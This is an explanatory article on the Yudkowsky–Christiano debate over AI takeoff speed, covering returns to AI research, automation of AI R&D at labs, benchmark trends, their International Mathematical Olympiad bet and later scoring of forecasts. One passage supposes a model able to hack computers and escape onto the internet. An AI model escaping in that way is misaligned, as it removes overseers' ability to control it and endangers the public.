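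Alexander later co-wrote a faster scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo and three others. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. That would leave little time in between for a four-year doubling of world output, even though each step in the scenario leads to the next.

More recent work concentrates on a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate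 with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
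| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what Ho and Whitfill's average figures would imply after full automation. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in Christiano's rough series. If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

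Tadepalli argues that r isn't enough by itself. More efficient AI supplies more AI researchers, but the tasks AI can't do still have to wait for people. If the stock of computers is fixed, more capable AI can do more of the tasks only by spreading the same amount of labour across them. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Both did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

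Limited computing power for experiments might be another obstacle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if extra thinking is a poor enough substitute for extra computing power, software improvements alone could cause an explosion only under conditions in which a constant number of human researchers would also cause one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Laboratories may need increasingly large experiments to learn what works in larger systems, or they may get better at predicting it from small experiments.

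### AI in AI research so far

AI has already taken over parts of AI research but not all of it, as Alexander expected. Chan and colleagues report figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

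These numbers don't directly measure how much faster progress becomes. In the simple labour model above, automating 26% of the work makes all of it get done only about 1.35 times as fast, although AI also helps people with the rest. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, judge that the productivity gains are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

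Google DeepMind found even less effect. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on measurements, but AI's contribution could have grown while the index rose steadily if people's own research was becoming harder.

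### What a smooth line predicts

When Christiano proposed comparing AI's rate of progress in 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Even if some measure of AI rises smoothly, the abilities people care about might not. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

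Matthew Barnett raised the issue in the comments on the dialogue with a graph of language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 20.5. Barnett thought this was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend, so he didn't find GPT-3 very shocking.

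Gwern replied that GPT-3 was important because it could do many things nobody had predicted from the trend, not because of its Penn Treebank score. Nobody could tell from the scores when a useless model would become useful. Gwern imagined asking a forecaster at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster can offer to project future scores but doesn't know which one would give a model that ability.

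It now looks doubtful that perplexity can show when AI has reached human level, though Gwern allowed that it could do at least that. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* rejects a common comparison that put human perplexity at about 12, which would make people much better predictors than GPT-3. Its results indicate that a model can be better than people at predicting text long before it can do everything else they do.

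Barnett answered that researchers do study how perplexity relates to useful abilities. In tests of a Google chatbot, lower perplexity correlated closely with higher human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. He accepted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, might appear more suddenly, but found it suspicious that the sudden changes always seemed to be in things that were hard to measure.

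Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument a shell game in which abilities jump, gradualists point to a different quantity that rose smoothly, and they then tell everyone to expect smooth abilities. He thinks someone could find steady trends behind even the end of the world in hindsight. Christiano called the charge "totally bogus" and offered to predict revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark. His offer answers the accusation that he predicts only perplexity, but such predictions wouldn't show which level of revenue or which benchmark score comes just before a dangerous ability.

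The choice of scale also matters. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that this could rise to infinity simply because a model had become perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work.

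METR's trend has been steady enough to extrapolate, but its slope has changed. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 overall, but every 131 days from 2023. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar change in an index that combines many benchmarks, which began rising about 1.9 times as fast in 2024. Christiano's view allows for this kind of acceleration, but a forecast that extended the earlier line would have been too low.

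A trend can also slow down. Gwern described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels out, and the overall trend continues only if another method arrives. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies this idea to METR's data, with one curve for basic language models and another for models trained to reason at length. Its forecast matches an exponential one until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, so they are a poor test of whether the newest models have followed the flatter path.

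Gwern's argument can also be applied to the mathematics results of 2026, which came after the original debate. The LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a full year was four. Google DeepMind's capability index had been rising steadily up to October, so somebody watching only the index would have had little reason to expect the sudden change in mathematics.

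A gradualist can reply that nobody gets credit for solving most of a famous open problem, so an AI that improved steadily might solve none for years and then many at once. Aeroplanes similarly improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic. This explanation is plausible, but a gradualist who gives it concedes Yudkowsky's point that the abilities people notice can jump. Such a jump wouldn't contradict Christiano's forecast about world output, since a proof can be famous without making anyone much richer.

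## The bets, and how the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 dialogue, and many of the comments beneath it, looking for something to bet on. Christiano wanted bets partly because he was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying events surprise people who think like Christiano, which Christiano thought was nonsense. He argued that anyone who wants credit for foresight has to make predictions in advance, and he offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology of Yudkowsky's choice.

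### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky summed up his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. Both stories mostly predict that current trends will continue for the next few years, and Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the two worlds would look the same to us until we died.

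Christiano also thought about revenue and investment, which Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert on. Yudkowsky expects abrupt changes but doesn't claim to know where they will come, so he spreads his probability over many outcomes. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years, or if they improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted them. Christiano had argued earlier that someone whose forecast is "who knows, could be anything" should be surprised each time the boring thing happens.

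That is correct as a matter of probability, but each surprise is small, so it takes many to show anything. Christiano gave the example of eight unlikely events to which he assigns 4% each and Yudkowsky 12%, though they never found eight such events. If none of them happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)^8, or about 2. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

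The central disagreement, about world output, was also hard to bet on because Yudkowsky could win only as the world was ending. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before then. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from pandemics, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true.

Christiano later proposed a longer version. He gave a 25% chance that output would grow by more than 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045, with both men agreeing that automation was the cause. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this condition is much easier to meet than a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that these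 terms were unsatisfying. Growth has stayed far below 10% since then, so this forecast has so far favored neither man.

Yudkowsky named some events that he considered more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. They included the four-year doubling, average programmers earning $10 million a year, and a developer spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect there would ever be many such programmers, and he thought people would have to confront the dangers of AI well before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He suggested betting on less extreme versions, such as a $1 billion training run.

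### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally disagreed about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems. In November 2021, Christiano guessed that in five years automated systems would solve about 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that is easy for computers. Yudkowsky suspected that the field lacked one key method, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He wouldn't have been surprised by a run of shocking results in 2023 and an Olympiad win in 2024.

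Christiano first put the chance of an AI gold medal at about 1% by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking through past contests and noticing how often solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold. Yudkowsky, who like Christiano had not studied the question for long, said 16% or more after another commenter told him that Metaculus forecasters put the chance at about 8%.

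Christiano published the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Alexander's post loosely gives the deadline as "before 2025", and the difference mattered because no AI had won gold by the end of 2024.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money. They measured it in bits, where one bit means the winner gave the actual result twice the probability that the loser did. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

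| Result | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log2(0.16/0.08) | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | log2(0.92/0.84) | About 0.13 bits, or one eighth, to Christiano |

Yudkowsky could gain more because he had given the unlikely event the higher chance. But his expected gain was only 0.05 bits if 16% was the right figure, and Christiano's was 0.04 bits if 8% was right. Christiano originally wrote that somebody who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. When a commenter objected that this was far too strong for a question that neither man had spent more than a few hours on, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

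He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was worth a silver medal. Christiano had said that he considered silver or bronze much likelier than gold and that neither would change his mind. The systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

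A year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and won gold. Both failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held for all four contests. He got no credit for it because Yudkowsky had never given a number for it. Christiano had also guessed that a gold-winning AI would have only a 20% chance of solving all six. But his forecast for the shortlist was much too low.

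Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky won the main bet. Manifold, a site where users trade on predictions with play money, had a market on whether an AI would win gold by 2025, and it resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky has since claimed the win and described it as one of the few times his peers had managed to put forward a clear bet against him.

### What the gold medal was evidence of

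Christiano had said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by 2.3, so he expected to learn at least as much about the speed of takeoff as about its date. He reasoned that a win would suggest that progress depends more on where people happen to direct their engineering effort and less on gradual increases in model size.

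But in the same post, he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

The way the medal was won weakens the case for the larger of his two updates. One commenter who had judged olympiads had expected special-purpose tools, such as a geometry solver combined with programs for particular kinds of equation, to solve many of the problems. Instead, the winners in 2025 were language models from two of the world's best-funded laboratories. The result is therefore good evidence that AI was progressing faster than Christiano had expected, but it does little to show that a neglected side project can suddenly overtake the industry.

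Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further and argues that the medal showed almost no new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad that May, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The easier problems could mostly be solved with the obvious approach, while the last required creativity and a long proof. The contest therefore had no problems in the difficulty range where a moderately better model could have stood out.

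Epoch AI credits the models with reliability, since each had one chance to submit its proofs and made no logical errors in the five it solved. The analysis also bears out a worry that Christiano raised in the comments under his 2022 post. He thought that an AI with four attempts would probably get at least one contest that suited it, and that most of its chance of a gold medal came from this possibility. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

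Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because the bet tested forecasts made in 2021 about what AI would be able to do by 2025. But if Epoch AI is right, the medal was another in a series of small steps, which is how Christiano expects AI to improve.

### Spending, coding tools and chips

Christiano's most successful forecast was that spending on AI and hardware research would reach something like trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, with companies spending largely in the hope of future profits. In 2021 he estimated that they were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. Yudkowsky said the forecast sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulation would keep AI from earning the profits needed to attract so much investment.

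Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported that the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Because of this investment, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in, which fits Christiano's expectation that companies would invest ahead of their profits.

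These figures include buildings and equipment as well as research, so they don't quite measure what Christiano was forecasting. They still count against Yudkowsky's argument that regulation would hold back investment. Chatbots and coding assistants needed few of the permits that slow down housing or medicine. The four companies' capital spending is growing by about 80% this year, which is very fast but far short of the tenfold jump that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

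Christiano did worse on income from coding tools. The first version of Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed almost useless to him. He expected Codex's income to rise quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else but that", but they couldn't agree on how to measure a jump.

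Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in income anywhere, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex. Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. That is more than five doublings from $10 million, which would make $320 million. This would probably have been Yudkowsky's best bet, had he made it. But one product's income can jump because customers switch from another, and Christiano's broader prediction has held up better. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and a substantial effect on programmers' speed well before any catastrophe.

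Christiano was wrong about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He thought competitors would erode its large markup, and he predicted that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He suggested comparing it with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his holdings in semiconductor companies rose by 50% and Nvidia by 70%. Between the conversation and the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. This is little evidence about takeoff, but Nvidia kept its lead for years in a lucrative market with many competitors, which is weak evidence against the view that competition quickly closes gaps.

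### Later readings of the debate

In 2021, Christiano described another disagreement with Yudkowsky that he couldn't turn into a bet. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, while Christiano expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky had once drawn a chart of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein were almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. In 2025, when someone on X called the chart completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein.

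Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, started a discussion of this admission on LessWrong. Adam Scholl, another commenter, objected that the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and that nothing had happened to refute that. Yudkowsky then explained that he was conceding he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and this concession counts in Christiano's favor.

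Yudkowsky added that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's models of 2024. Other participants replied that a few years is still far slower than people used to predict. In 2008, Yudkowsky had written of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once illustrated a fast takeoff with an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

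One participant in the same discussion reread part of the 2021 dialogue and judged Christiano mildly ahead, because he had predicted more investment and revenue before human-level AI and smoother improvement in coding. The participant counted Nvidia against Christiano, and the Olympiad against both his forecast and his side of the debate, but found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions. That judgment seems fair so far, except that revenue from coding tools was less smooth than Christiano expected.

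Scholl thinks such scores miss the main question. Christiano's slow takeoff requires AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems arrive, and in 2025 Scholl saw no discernible effect on world output. He argued that if takeoff had already begun, or was due within a few years, it would be the kind Christiano calls fast. Scholl expected neither. Another commenter answered that takeoff had begun in an unexpected form, with AI better than most people at some things and much worse at others. This may describe current AI well, but it doesn't address Scholl's point about world output.

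Kokotajlo had made a related argument during the original debate. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, he reasoned, then on Christiano's view the economy should double from 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029, and should probably have been accelerating already. A slow takeoff is therefore hard to reconcile with powerful AI arriving soon. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano agreed that human-level AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, but this mainly made him doubt that it would come so soon, whereas it mainly made Kokotajlo doubt a slow takeoff.

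Five more years of ordinary growth have sharpened the conflict. Suppose output grows by about 3% in 2026 and first doubles within a single year in 2030. For that to count as a slow takeoff with a doubling over 2026 to 2029, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Christiano allowed for something like this in the dialogue. He said that if everything came to a head as early as 2025, the assumptions behind his forecast would have failed and he wouldn't have much confidence in it.
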